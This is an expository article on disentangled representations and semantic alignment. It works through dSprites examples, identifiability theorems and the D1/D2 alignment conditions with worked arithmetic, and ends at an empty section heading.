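# Semantic alignment and disentanglement: when learned factors match generative factors without keeping their meaning

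## Generative factors, learned units and the map between them

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers into which a model turns an input such as an image. Each position in the list is a learned unit. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each unit depends on at most one of the underlying factors that produced the input, so that one unit might follow an object's size and another its colour. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, describe each such unit as representing "a single human-interpretable feature" of the data. That description combines two properties, tracking a single factor and being interpretable to a person. Whether a person can tell what a unit means when it tracks exactly one factor depends on how the factor determines the unit's value, and stating that precisely takes a little notation.

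### From factors to units

A generative factor is a variable, such as size or colour, that helps determine an observation. Nobody has a full list of the factors behind ordinary photographs, so researchers study disentanglement largely on artificial data whose factors they set themselves. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 images of a white square, ellipse or heart, one for every combination of shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position.

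The rest of the discussion needs only two of these factors, the size G₁ and the horizontal position G₂, so the shape, its rotation and its vertical position stay fixed. In dSprites, size takes six values from 0.5 to 1 and horizontal position takes 32 values from 0 to 1, which gives 192 images. The arithmetic is easier if both vary continuously over those ranges. A setting such as G = (0.8, 0.5) determines an observation X, in this case a picture of a fairly large shape halfway across the picture. The model receives only the pixels, which its encoder, usually a neural network, turns into the units M = (M₁, M₂).

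The factor-to-unit map, α, combines the two steps of drawing a picture from a chosen size and position and encoding that picture as unit values. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, allow α to be random, because many pictures can share the same factors and an encoder can return probabilities instead of fixed values. For each setting of the factors, α then gives a distribution over the units, averaged over all the pictures that the setting could produce. In the example with size and position, α is an ordinary function that a researcher could tabulate by encoding all 192 images.

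A bad α can be attributed to the encoder only if different settings of the factors always produce different observations, as Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) require in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*. A square violates this assumption when rotation is a factor, because it looks the same after a quarter turn. No encoder could recover the rotation from the image, so the problem is the choice of factors.

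### Four kinds of map

How much a person can read from a unit depends on how α transforms the factors. The table shows one map of each kind applied to a shape of size 0.8 at position 0.5, and then to the same shape enlarged to 0.9.

| Kind of map | M₁ | M₂ | Units at (0.8, 0.5) | Units at (0.9, 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering and rescaling | 100 × G₂ | −2 × G₁ | (50, −1.6) | (50, −1.8) |
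| Element-wise invertible | G₁³ | G₂² | (0.512, 0.25) | (0.729, 0.25) |
| Invertible but mixing | G₁ + G₂ | G₁ − G₂ | (1.3, 0.3) | (1.4, 0.4) |
| Non-invertible | (G₁ − 0.75)² | G₂ | (0.0025, 0.5) | (0.0225, 0.5) |

Reordering and rescaling does little more than swap the columns of a spreadsheet and change the units of measurement. The sign may also flip, as it does for size here. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sensors on an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. An encoder that outputs (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) has recovered all four, each on its own scale.

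An element-wise map also treats every factor separately, but it may rescale each factor nonlinearly. In the table, the first unit is the cube of the size, and taking the cube root of 0.512 gives back 0.8. Joshi and colleagues require each of these one-factor functions to be smooth as well as invertible. A continuous invertible function of one number must either always increase or always decrease, so it keeps or reverses the order of the sizes. Without continuity, the outputs can be in any order. For the six sizes in dSprites, from smallest to largest, a unit could output 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3. Each output belongs to exactly one size, so the map is invertible, but a person who saw the outputs for two neighbouring sizes could not guess the next.

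The sum and difference in the third row also preserve all the information. The size is (1.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.8, and the position is (1.3 − 0.3)/2 = 0.5. But neither unit alone gives the size or the position. A value of 1.3 for M₁, for example, also fits a shape of size 0.9 at position 0.4. Even though this mixture is linear, about the mildest kind, a person needs both units and the formula to find the size.

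The non-invertible map loses information about size. The first unit is the squared difference between the size and 0.75, so sizes 0.7 and 0.8 both give 0.0025. No later formula can tell the two sizes apart, even though the unit depends only on size.

### Changing one factor by hand

Enlarging the shape from 0.8 to 0.9 while leaving it in place is an intervention. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) define an intervention as externally setting a variable to a chosen value, so that its previous causes no longer affect it. This one is usually written do(G₁ ← 0.9). Moran and Aragam point out that intervening on a single pixel would rarely be meaningful, but rotating or moving the object in a picture intervenes on a factor behind the pixels.

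Interventions matter because factors can be correlated without influencing each other. Suppose someone photographs real shapes and tends to put the large ones on the right. A unit that depends only on position will correlate with size in these photographs, and a researcher who looks only at correlations may name it "size". Enlarging a shape without moving it would reveal the mistake, because the unit's value would not change. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, give the example of objects from 3D printers that can print certain shapes only in some colours. Shape and colour are correlated in such data, but they still count as separate factors because changing one does not change the other. In dSprites, the factors are uncorrelated because every combination of their values occurs exactly once.

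Some lists of factors do not permit this kind of test. In the circuit of Joshi and colleagues, voltage equals current times resistance, and resistance depends on temperature. All four quantities are measurable, but only two can vary freely. For example, nobody can raise the voltage while holding the current and resistance fixed. "One factor per unit" has a clear meaning only for factors that someone could, in principle, set one at a time.

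### Two definitions of disentanglement

Suter and colleagues wrote that the field had no universal definition of disentanglement, but that the most widely accepted notion was that one unit should capture information about only one factor. This is the weaker of two definitions that people often confuse. Marconato and colleagues state it in terms of interventions. For every unit, there must be some factor such that, while that factor stays fixed, no forced change to the other factors moves the unit. The sum G₁ + G₂ fails this test. With the size held at 0.8, shifting the shape from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the unit from 1.3 to 1.4. Changing the size while the position is held fixed also moves it. The other three maps in the table pass, including the one that confuses sizes 0.7 and 0.8.

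Under the stricter definition, the units must equal the factors, except that their order may differ and each factor may be transformed by its own invertible map. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) call this complete disentanglement in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. In their example, a scene contains a robot and a ball, and each learned coordinate corresponds to the horizontal position of exactly one of the two objects. Only the first two maps in the table meet this definition.

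The definitions differ most plainly when the units are constant. Suppose an encoder returns (7, 7) for every image, whatever the shape's size or position. No unit depends on any factor, so none depends on more than one, and the representation satisfies the weaker definition perfectly. It fails the stricter one because no function can recover the shape's size from a 7. Zhang and Sugiyama use the same kind of example, an encoder that maps every input to a single value, and call it "perfectly modular but also completely useless", where "modular" is their word for the weaker property.

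To fix this, they add a second requirement, explicitness, meaning that some decoder can recover all the factors from the units. Explicitness alone is not enough either, because an encoder that rotates the factors, much as taking their sum and difference does, is fully explicit but mixes them all. Zhang and Sugiyama prove that an encoder with both properties always has a decoder that recovers each factor from its own unit alone. This is in effect the stricter definition, with the order of the units fixed in advance.

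The definitions also differ on how many units may represent one factor. According to Mahon and colleagues, the original formulation requires only that each unit represent a single factor, and so seems to allow one factor to be spread over several units, while the common disentanglement scores assume a single unit per factor. Spreading a factor over several units can be sensible. Suter and colleagues give the example of an angle that a model encodes as a cosine and a sine. Each depends only on the angle, but both are needed to determine it. Mahon and colleagues object that a person looking for a factor would then have to search through sets of units, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of units.

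Even the stricter definition allows a unit that nobody can interpret. Lachapelle and colleagues' version assumes continuous factors and smooth maps, which rules out shuffled outputs. But when a factor takes discrete values, as size does in dSprites, a unit that outputs 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3 for the six sizes in order still satisfies the definition, because its map is invertible and depends on only that factor. Identifiability theorems guarantee that any model fitting the data recovers the true factors up to some class of maps, and many of them allow the factors to be reordered and each one to be relabelled separately. Marconato and colleagues also require each map to be simple enough to keep the factor's meaning, a condition called semantic alignment.

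### Why interpretability research wanted disentanglement

The early case for disentanglement rested mainly on robustness rather than human interpretability. In *Representation Learning*, a review of the field, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) started from the way factors interact in data. Light sources, object shapes and surface materials combine to produce an image, and a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They argued that a representation that separated these factors should be much more robust to such variation.

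Bengio and colleagues contrasted disentangling with learning invariant features, which ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task. It is often hard to know in advance what will be irrelevant, and the same features may have to serve several tasks. Suter and colleagues later gave the example of a robot that needs shape and position to grasp an object, but colour and position to point at all the red objects. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the most robust approach was to disentangle as many factors as possible while "discarding as little information about the data as is practical". A constant unit discards all of that information, so their advice is closer to the stricter definition than to the weaker one.

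Interpretability researchers had a further reason to take up the idea, because they want people to understand what a model computes. Many explanations of a model's decision are maps of the pixels that mattered most. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the highlighted pixels in a picture of a red sports car don't show whether the model relied on the car, its red color or its sportiness. If each unit carried one factor, an explanation could point to the factor itself, and a person could change one aspect of the input's description without changing the others. For both uses, the person needs to have the right name for the unit and be able to interpret its values.

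A concept-based model builds such units into a classifier. It first predicts concepts from the input, such as a bird's wing colour or beak shape, and then predicts the label from those concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) popularized the type in which the predicted label depends on the input only through the concepts, so a user can change the prediction by replacing a wrong concept with its true value. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) still takes this type as its starting point.

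A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, using a few active features from a dictionary. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this dictionary as having many more entries than the activations have dimensions. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is active. In the formulation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one learned direction per feature, weighted by that strength.

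## Why recovery up to order and relabelling may be enough

Two research fields try to recover the factors that produced a set of observations. Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) treats the factors as independent sources that an unknown function has mixed together. Causal representation learning also lets the factors influence one another. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a common standard of success that amounts to the stricter definition of disentanglement. Each unit must be an invertible function of one factor, but the function need not be simple. Researchers who accept this standard hold that mixing is the serious problem and that a leftover relabelling of each factor does little harm. Their argument starts from how little can be learned about mixing from the observations.

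### What the observations leave open

Suppose that a shape's size G₁ and horizontal position G₂, each measured in standard deviations from its average, follow independent standard normal distributions. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

M₁ = (G₁ − G₂)/√2 and M₂ = (G₁ + G₂)/√2

A shape one standard deviation larger than average, at the average position, has factors (1, 0) and units (0.71, 0.71). Both units mix size with position, yet they have exactly the same joint distribution as the factors. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly normal. The density of two independent standard normals depends only on the distance from the origin, and rotating the axes doesn't change that distance.

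Two processes could then have produced the pictures. One draws a size and a position at random and renders the shape. The other draws M₁ and M₂ at random, rotates them back by 45 degrees and renders the result. Both produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so fitting a model to the pictures cannot show which process produced them, however many pictures there are. Moran and Aragam describe the same problem in factor analysis, a classical method that models each observed feature as a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise. Rotating the factors and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the likelihood unchanged, so infinitely many tables of weights fit equally well.

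A well-known result is that linear ICA can recover linearly mixed independent factors up to order and scale if at most one of them is normal. This is possible because, among independent variables, only normal ones keep their joint distribution under every rotation. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, apply this result to the search for concepts inside trained networks.

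That solution fails when the mixing is nonlinear, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem assumes at least two factors, all independent and continuous, and a learner that receives only unlabelled observations. Under these conditions, infinitely many invertible functions leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every output depend on every factor.

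The proof builds such a function using the rotation from the normal case. It converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentiles to standard normal values, rotates those values, and then reverses the two conversions. For example, a shape at the 84th percentile of size and the 50th percentile of position has normal values of about (1, 0). A 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, 0.71), and converting back puts both new variables at the 76th percentile. The construction works for uniform factors as well as normal ones.

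So even if a method found units that matched the true factors perfectly, those units would mix the factors of another, equally good account of the same data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data. It also points out that real-world data may have special structure that the theorem ignores, and that this structure may lead some models to the right solution. The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data, so a working method has to rely on assumptions about both the model and the data.

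Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods meant to encourage disentanglement and seven data sets. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the method's penalty term raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes a training run's random choices. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels, as one would expect if mixed and unmixed solutions fit about equally well.

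### Structure that removes the mixing

One kind of extra structure is a second observed variable, such as a class label or a time index. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that the factors are independent given this variable and that their distributions change with it. Suppose the pictures come from several sessions, and in one session size has variance 4 and position has variance 1. The rotated units then have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in that session, so they are no longer independent within it, and the rotation violates the model's independence requirement.

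This works only if the distributions change enough. With n factors and k changing parameters per factor, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 values of the auxiliary variable, and the parameters must vary across them in sufficiently different ways. For example, two factors that change only in variance need at least three sessions. Different settings of the factors must again produce different pictures, apart from noise. Under further smoothness conditions, any model that fits the data recovers the factors up to order and an element-wise map.

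The kind of change between sessions also matters. If the factors are normally distributed and only their averages shift, the rotated units stay independent in every session and still mix the factors. In a simulation with five factors and 40 data segments with different variances, the method's units had an average correlation above 95% with their matched true factors. Three methods that did not use the auxiliary variable failed to recover the factors.

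Interventions provide another kind of structure. Moran and Aragam give the example of Perturb-Seq, in which biologists disable or activate chosen genes and measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells. A factor here might be a group of genes that act together. An intervention changes the mechanism that produces one factor and leaves the other factors' mechanisms unchanged, whereas in a mixed representation the same intervention would change the mechanisms of several units at once.

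*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) makes very few assumptions about how the factors influence each other or produce the data, but it requires perfect interventions, which cut a factor off from all its usual causes. For two factors, ordinary data plus one such intervention on each factor are enough to recover the factors up to order and relabelling, provided that the distributions avoid certain coincidences. For any number of factors, two different interventions on each are enough. The learner does not need to know which factor each intervention targeted.

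Class labels can also help recover the factors without labels for the factors themselves. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, give the example of sharks and turtles. Pictures of both involve the ocean, but only sharks are sleek predators and only turtles have shells. If the classes differ enough in which factors they involve, comparing them recovers every class-dependent factor up to order and an element-wise map. The labels "shark" and "turtle" separate the shell from the sleek body, but they do not identify which unit represents the shell.

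### Recovering factors from the features they affect

The methods above need labels, sessions or experiments. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses only the pattern of which factors affect which observed features. Anchor features are an older, stricter version of this idea. As Moran and Aragam describe them for factor analysis, every factor must have at least two observed features that depend on it alone. The *DSReg* theorem allows much more overlap between the sets of features that different factors affect.

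It applies to encoders that learn by predicting the representation of the next observation from that of the current one, without a decoder to reconstruct the observation. It builds on an earlier theorem about one such method, LeJEPA. That theorem assumes that the factors are independent standard normals and that each factor's next value is ρ times its current value plus fresh normal noise, with the same ρ between 0 and 1 for every factor. Training also forces the units to be independent standard normals. If the units are then as predictable as possible from one moment to the next, they must equal the factors up to a rotation or reflection.

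Nonlinear functions of a normal variable are harder to predict than linear ones, so any nonlinearity in a unit makes it less predictable. With ρ = 0.9, a factor has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, but its square has a correlation of only 0.81 with the next square. All rotations of the factors are equally predictable, however, so the encoder may still mix size with position.

To find the right rotation, Zheng and colleagues define a factor's footprint as the set of observed features that it affects. They make two assumptions:

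- **Structural Diversity:** no two factors have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another.
- **No cancellation:** when several factors affect the same feature, no fixed weighted sum of their effects is zero everywhere. Two factors that both change a pixel's brightness at constant rates would violate this, because a suitable mixture of them would leave the pixel unchanged.

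For every rotation of the units, the method then adds up the number of features each unit affects. It chooses a rotation with the lowest total. Mixing two factors produces units that each affect all the features either factor affects, which usually raises the total. The table shows this for a toy scene with a few observed features.

| Footprints | Count when separate | Count when mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
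| Cup position affects {1, 2}; knife position affects {2, 3} | 4 | 6 |
| Cup position affects {1, 2}; lighting affects {1, 2, 3} | 5 | 6 |
| Two factors both affect {1, 2} | 4 | 4 |

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a rotation with the lowest count still mixed some factors. Because a rotation is invertible, each mixed unit can be paired with one of the factors it contains, with no two units sharing a factor. Replacing each mixed unit with its paired factor cannot raise the count, since a combined footprint is at least as large as any of its parts.

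To show that the count falls, take a factor involved in the mixing whose footprint contains no other factor's footprint. The unit paired with it also contains a second factor, whose footprint includes at least one feature outside the first factor's footprint. Replacing that unit with the first factor removes at least one pair, which contradicts the assumption that the count was the lowest. So every rotation with the lowest count leaves each unit equal to one factor, up to order and sign.

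In the experiments, Zheng and colleagues replace the count with the sum of the absolute values of the estimated effects, which is easier to minimise. The theorem does not cover this substitute, but the results follow its predictions closely. Recovery was nearly perfect when footprints were nested, and even when they differed in a single feature. When two footprints were identical, the method isolated the pair from everything else but could not separate the two from each other. On encoders trained from pixels, the method did as well as a rotation fitted using the true factor values. All the benchmarks were simulated or rendered, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

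### Why the theorems stop there

Auxiliary variables, interventions and footprints all remove mixing, but none can distinguish size from its cube. In any model that fits the data, we can replace the size factor with its cube and have the generator take the cube root before drawing the picture, and the pictures will not change. If size was independent of position within each session, so is its cube. Intervening on size also intervenes on its cube, and both affect the same pixels.

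The same applies to the order of the units and to their direction. A unit that increases as shapes shrink describes the pictures just as well as one that increases as they grow. Unlabelled data doesn't contain the name "size", a unit of measurement or a convention about which end of the scale is positive. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no interventional data can resolve the ambiguities that their theorem leaves, so a better proof could not remove them.

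Some theorems leave less undetermined. The *DSReg* theorem leaves only order and sign, and *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) leaves order and scale, which it shows to be the best possible result in its setting. Both assume more about the factors. For example, the premise of *DSReg* excludes the cube of a standard normal variable, because the cube is not normal. But if the logarithm of size were normal and changed over time in the assumed way, the same theorem would recover the logarithm instead of size. The extra precision comes from assuming a scale on which the factors behave simply, which need not be the scale people use.

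### Why the remaining ambiguity may be harmless

Khemakhem and colleagues wrote that the remaining element-wise transformations "may be inconsequential in many applications". *DSReg* leaves the order and signs of the variables undetermined, but Zheng, Klindt and colleagues say this ambiguity "keeps each variable individually meaningful". Li and colleagues are more cautious, requiring that any remaining ambiguity preserve enough structure for people to interpret the factors causally and reason about interventions. An element-wise map plausibly meets that requirement, because each unit depends only on its own factor.

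The clearest benefit of recovery up to order and relabelling is that changing one unit still changes only one factor. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one unit mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife. The rotated units mix size and position in the same way, so adding 1 to M₁ while holding M₂ fixed raises the size by 0.71 and lowers the position by 0.71. Changing a unit that equals the cube of the size changes only the size, although a controller has to learn how far to change the unit.

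Recovery up to order and relabelling matters most for programs that use only a few units at a time. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues scrambled the true factors of several simulated environments with a random rotation and compared the scrambled units with the ones their method recovered. The six tests included editing images, learning to control objects from a few examples and detecting surprising changes. The recovered units did better on all six, and in nearly every run. A linear readout that could use all the units did equally well with either set, because a rotation loses no information.

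A second argument is that separate factors should be easier to reuse in new tasks, where training can adjust for any relabelling of individual units. The evidence for this was weak for a long time. Locatello and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 100 examples with classifiers trained on 10,000 and found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably narrow the gap in accuracy. They cautioned that their models had not reliably produced disentangled representations, so the experiment could not show whether real disentanglement would help. The control test in *DSReg* gave more favourable results, but it used environments whose factors were known and cleanly defined.

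Separate units also help to explain a model's decisions. Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures had dark backgrounds, and the classifier had learned to rely on darkness. An explanation can only reveal this if it separates the contribution of darkness from that of other factors, such as the colour of fire. In a linear classifier, the scale of the darkness unit doesn't affect its contribution, because doubling the unit's value and halving its weight gives the same product.

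People can work out what the units mean after training. If the model can generate pictures, they can vary one unit and see what changes. Khemakhem and colleagues expected this kind of generator to help researchers investigate the meaning of the recovered factors. With some labels, researchers can also plot each unit against a known factor such as size and find the curve that relates them, though the number of labels needed depends on how complicated the curve is. If each unit mixes several factors, no such curve exists, because the same size occurs with many values of any one unit.

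Engineers already use relabelled quantities. The decibel scale is a logarithm of sound power, and they still treat it as a measure of sound. The relabelling is harmless because they know the formula. Similarly, the robot learns from its own attempts which direction moves the cup left, and annotations supply the missing names and units of measurement. The argument is strongest for uses that come with a source of this information, which a person who sees only the value of an unnamed unit in the model does not have.

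### When the assumptions fail

All of this depends on the units being separate, which the theorems guarantee only under their assumptions. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, write that such assumptions are rarely verifiable in practice and that most guarantees fail under even mild violations. The failure can also go unnoticed, because a mixed representation can fit the data exactly as well as a separated one, without worsening the training loss or the quality of generated pictures.

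Real data often violate the assumption that factors are independent. Darkness and jack-o'-lanterns tend to appear together, and so do certain wing and head colours in birds. Methods that look for independent factors, such as linear ICA, are then no longer guaranteed to recover them. Leemann and colleagues instead rely on how factors affect images. If a bird's wings, legs and head each depend on different factors, small changes in those factors affect separate groups of pixels, and this is enough to recover even correlated factors up to order and scale. Their method also assumes that the network's internal representation contains the factors as straight directions.

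Interventions such as drugs and gene edits may also be imperfect, weakening the influence of a factor's usual causes without removing it. For these cases, *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* proves a weaker result, which recovers the causal order of the factors but does not guarantee recovery of each individual factor. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published version of their theorem that it also covered discrete observations. They later withdrew that claim after finding an error in that part of the proof, although their simulations suggested that recovery may still be possible with discrete observations.

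Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems describe a model that matches the data distribution exactly. Khemakhem and colleagues guarantee that their training method finds the right solution in the limit of infinite data, provided that the encoder is flexible enough and training reaches the best possible value of its objective. A real model is trained on finite data, and training may stop at a worse value. *DSReg* allows for some error of this kind, showing that the chosen rotation is close to a correct one if the estimated effects of the factors are close enough to the true ones.

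The recent paper *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, examines which factors can still be separated when full recovery isn't possible. It uses no auxiliary variables or interventions, only basic conditions such as smoothness and invertibility, and a preference for models in which each factor affects few features. Consider an image of a cup and a knife under the same lamp. The lamp's brightness affects the pixels of both objects, while the cup's position and colour affect only the cup's pixels. The theorem shows that the shared factor can be separated from the factors that belong to one object, and the cup's factors from the knife's. But if the cup's position and colour affect exactly the same pixels, they may remain mixed, and a person who tried to move the cup by changing one unit could also change its colour.

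## Why preserving meaning may need a further condition

Even if a method separates size from position perfectly, so that one unit depends on size alone, the unit could encode size in different ways. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) observed in *GlanceNets* that disentanglement does not require the map between a factor and its matching unit to preserve the factor's meaning. To make the concepts in concept-based models such as GlanceNets interpretable, they proposed alignment, which adds a second condition to disentanglement.

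They consider a representation interpretable if a model and a person can use it to exchange messages, which requires both to attach the same or similar meanings to their concepts. Nobody can observe a person's concepts directly, so they assume that people already understand some of the generative factors and use those factors in place of human concepts, an assumption they later dropped. Examples of such factors are size and position in dSprites, and hair colour and nose size in photographs of celebrities.

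*GlanceNets* notes that it is hard to say in general which maps preserve meaning, but easy to give examples. Leaving the factors unchanged, reordering them or rescaling each one preserves meaning. Mixing them usually does not, because a user could hardly tell what a unit that blends head tilt, hair colour and nose size means. There are exceptions, such as a rotated pair of coordinates, which still describes a position intuitively, but excluding all mixing is the cautious choice. The paper's first condition is therefore disentanglement. The second is that the map from each factor to its unit must be monotone, meaning that it always increases or always decreases.

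### The 2023 definition

A year later, in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues restated the definition in a more general form. They write each unit that a person is supposed to understand as

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

Here π(j) is the factor to which unit j belongs, μⱼ is the map from that factor to the unit, and Nⱼ is independent noise. The representation is aligned if it meets two conditions:

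- **D1:** As long as its own factor stays fixed, a unit does not change, even when someone forcibly changes all the other factors. Every interpretable factor must also have at least one unit.
- **D2:** The unit's average over the noise is a monotone function of its factor. Either a larger value of the factor always gives a higher average, or it always gives a lower one.

The "other factors" in D1 include those that nobody can name, so a unit that changes with size but also with some obscure property of the lighting fails the condition. A model may have other units that meet neither condition, for example to help reconstruct the image, as long as it does not use them to communicate with people.

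The 2022 definition had no noise term. Marconato and colleagues told reviewers at *Entropy*, the journal that published the 2023 paper, that they added one because a learned encoder is never exact. D2 therefore requires only the average output to be monotone and puts no limit on the noise in a single output. Suppose the six sizes in dSprites are numbered from 1 to 6, and a unit outputs the size number plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The averages rise from 1 to 6, so D2 holds, but the outputs for one picture of size 3 and one of size 4 will be in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

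The average must also differ between any two values of the factor. A constant unit therefore fails D2, although it satisfies the weaker definition of disentanglement. A unit also fails D2 if its average is always zero but its readings spread out more as the shape grows, even though a person could estimate the size from many such readings.

### Measuring insulation by intervention

D1 relies on post-interventional disagreement (PIDA), a measure from Suter and colleagues. To calculate it for one unit and one factor, a researcher sets the factor to a chosen value, lets the other factors vary as usual, and records the unit's distribution. The researcher then keeps the factor at that value, sets the others to particular values, and records the distribution again. PIDA is the distance between the two distributions.

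For the unit that adds size and position, distance can be measured as the difference between averages. With size set to 0.8 and position spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unit averages 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Forcing the position to 1 raises the average to 1.8, so PIDA is 0.5. Forcing the position to 0.5 instead leaves the average at 1.3, so PIDA is zero. The result therefore depends on which intervention the researcher tries.

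EMPIDA, the expected maximal version, removes this dependence. For each value of the chosen factor, it takes the largest PIDA that any forced setting of the other factors can produce. It then averages these maxima, weighting each by how often its value occurs. For the sum, the maximum is 0.5 at every size, so the EMPIDA for size is 0.5. If position is the chosen factor instead, sizes average 0.75 and range from 0.5 to 1, so the EMPIDA is 0.25.

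Suter and colleagues chose the worst case because they cared about robustness, and a rare failure can have little effect on an average. For example, a unit might equal the size at every position except the rightmost of the 32, where it is 3 higher. Its PIDA is 0.18 averaged over positions, but 2.91 in the worst case.

Suter and colleagues also found a related fault in a real unit, from a model trained on images that varied in shape, scale, orientation and position. The unit's average response was almost a linear function of scale, but changing position or orientation could still shift its response considerably. The unit therefore fails D1, even though its average response looks orderly enough for D2.

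Their version of PIDA compares averages, whereas Marconato and colleagues allow any standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This matters for a unit whose average depends only on size but whose noise grows as the shape moves right. Moving the shape then changes the unit's distribution without changing its average.

With EMPIDA in hand, Marconato and colleagues can state the weaker definition of disentanglement as an equation:

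maxⱼ minᵢ EMPIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ) = 0

For each unit, the minimum gives the factor that best insulates it, and the maximum gives the worst-insulated unit. When the two units encode the sum and difference of size and position, the minimum is 0.25 for both, so the left side is 0.25 and the representation is not disentangled.

### Why D1 is equivalent to disentanglement

Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 holds exactly when this equation does. The proof that D1 implies the equation is short. Suppose D1 holds and a unit belongs to size. At a given size, the unit has the same distribution at every position, so averaging over positions gives that same distribution. PIDA then compares two identical distributions, whatever size and position the researcher chooses, so EMPIDA is zero.

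For the other direction, suppose a unit's EMPIDA for size is zero. EMPIDA is an average of worst cases, none of which can be negative, so the worst case must be zero at every size that occurs. At each of those sizes, every forced position therefore gives the same distribution as the average over positions, and so the same distribution as every other position. The unit then depends only on size, as D1 requires. The published proof instead argues by contradiction. It supposes that a unit depends on two or more factors and shows that its EMPIDA can be zero only if it depends on one.

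The equivalence covers the insulation of the units but not the rule that every interpretable factor must have a unit. For example, an encoder with two units that both output size satisfies the equation but fails D1 as Marconato and colleagues wrote it, because it has no unit for position.

The proof uses no property of μⱼ, the map from the factor to the unit, so D1 would hold whether μⱼ were a straight line, a cubic function or an arbitrary table of values. One map that satisfies D1 but fails D2 is enough to show that alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement.

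### Shuffled and folded sizes

Suppose a unit encodes sizes 1 to 6 as 4, 1, 6, 3, 5, 2 and gives the same reading wherever the shape is. Its EMPIDA for size is zero, so it satisfies D1. Each reading corresponds to exactly one size, so the unit also keeps all log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits needed to identify one of six equally likely sizes. The unit carries no information about position, because size and position are independent in dSprites.

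Its readings are nonetheless almost unrelated to the order of the sizes. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two lists agree in order, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for complete reversal. The six sizes and their readings differ by 3, 1, 3, 1, 0 and 4, and the squares of these differences add up to 36. The correlation is therefore

1 − (6 × 36)/(6 × 35) ≈ −0.03

Comparing sizes in pairs gives the same impression. The larger size has the higher reading in 7 of the 15 possible pairs and the lower reading in the other 8, so someone who sees the reading go up learns almost nothing about whether the shape grew.

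A folded map fails differently, by giving two sizes the same reading. One example is the non-invertible map in the earlier table, the squared difference between size and 0.75. In dSprites, it gives the same reading to the smallest and largest sizes, to the second smallest and second largest, and to the two middle sizes. The table below numbers these three readings 1 to 3 and compares the map with others. All five maps satisfy D1.

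| Map | Readings for sizes 1 to 6 | Bits about size | Rank correlation | Satisfies D2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cubed | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216 | 2.58 | 1 | Yes |
| Shuffled | 4, 1, 6, 3, 5, 2 | 2.58 | −0.03 | No |
| Folded | 3, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.58 | 0 | No |
| Levelling off | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 2.25 | 0.99 | No |
| Constant | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0 | Undefined | No |

The fold loses exactly one bit, because each reading could come from two equally likely sizes. The unit that levels off nearly satisfies D2 and fails only because it cannot distinguish the two largest sizes. The stricter definition of disentanglement, which requires an invertible map for each factor, already excludes the last three rows but allows the shuffled unit, which only D2 excludes.

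D2 adds to the stricter definition when a factor has separate levels, such as the six sizes in dSprites. It adds nothing for continuous factors and continuous maps, because an invertible map is then already monotone. Marconato and colleagues note that recovering factors up to monotone element-wise maps amounts to alignment with those factors. Many of the recovery theorems for continuous factors therefore imply D2 when their assumptions hold, even though they don't state it.

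### The name-transfer game
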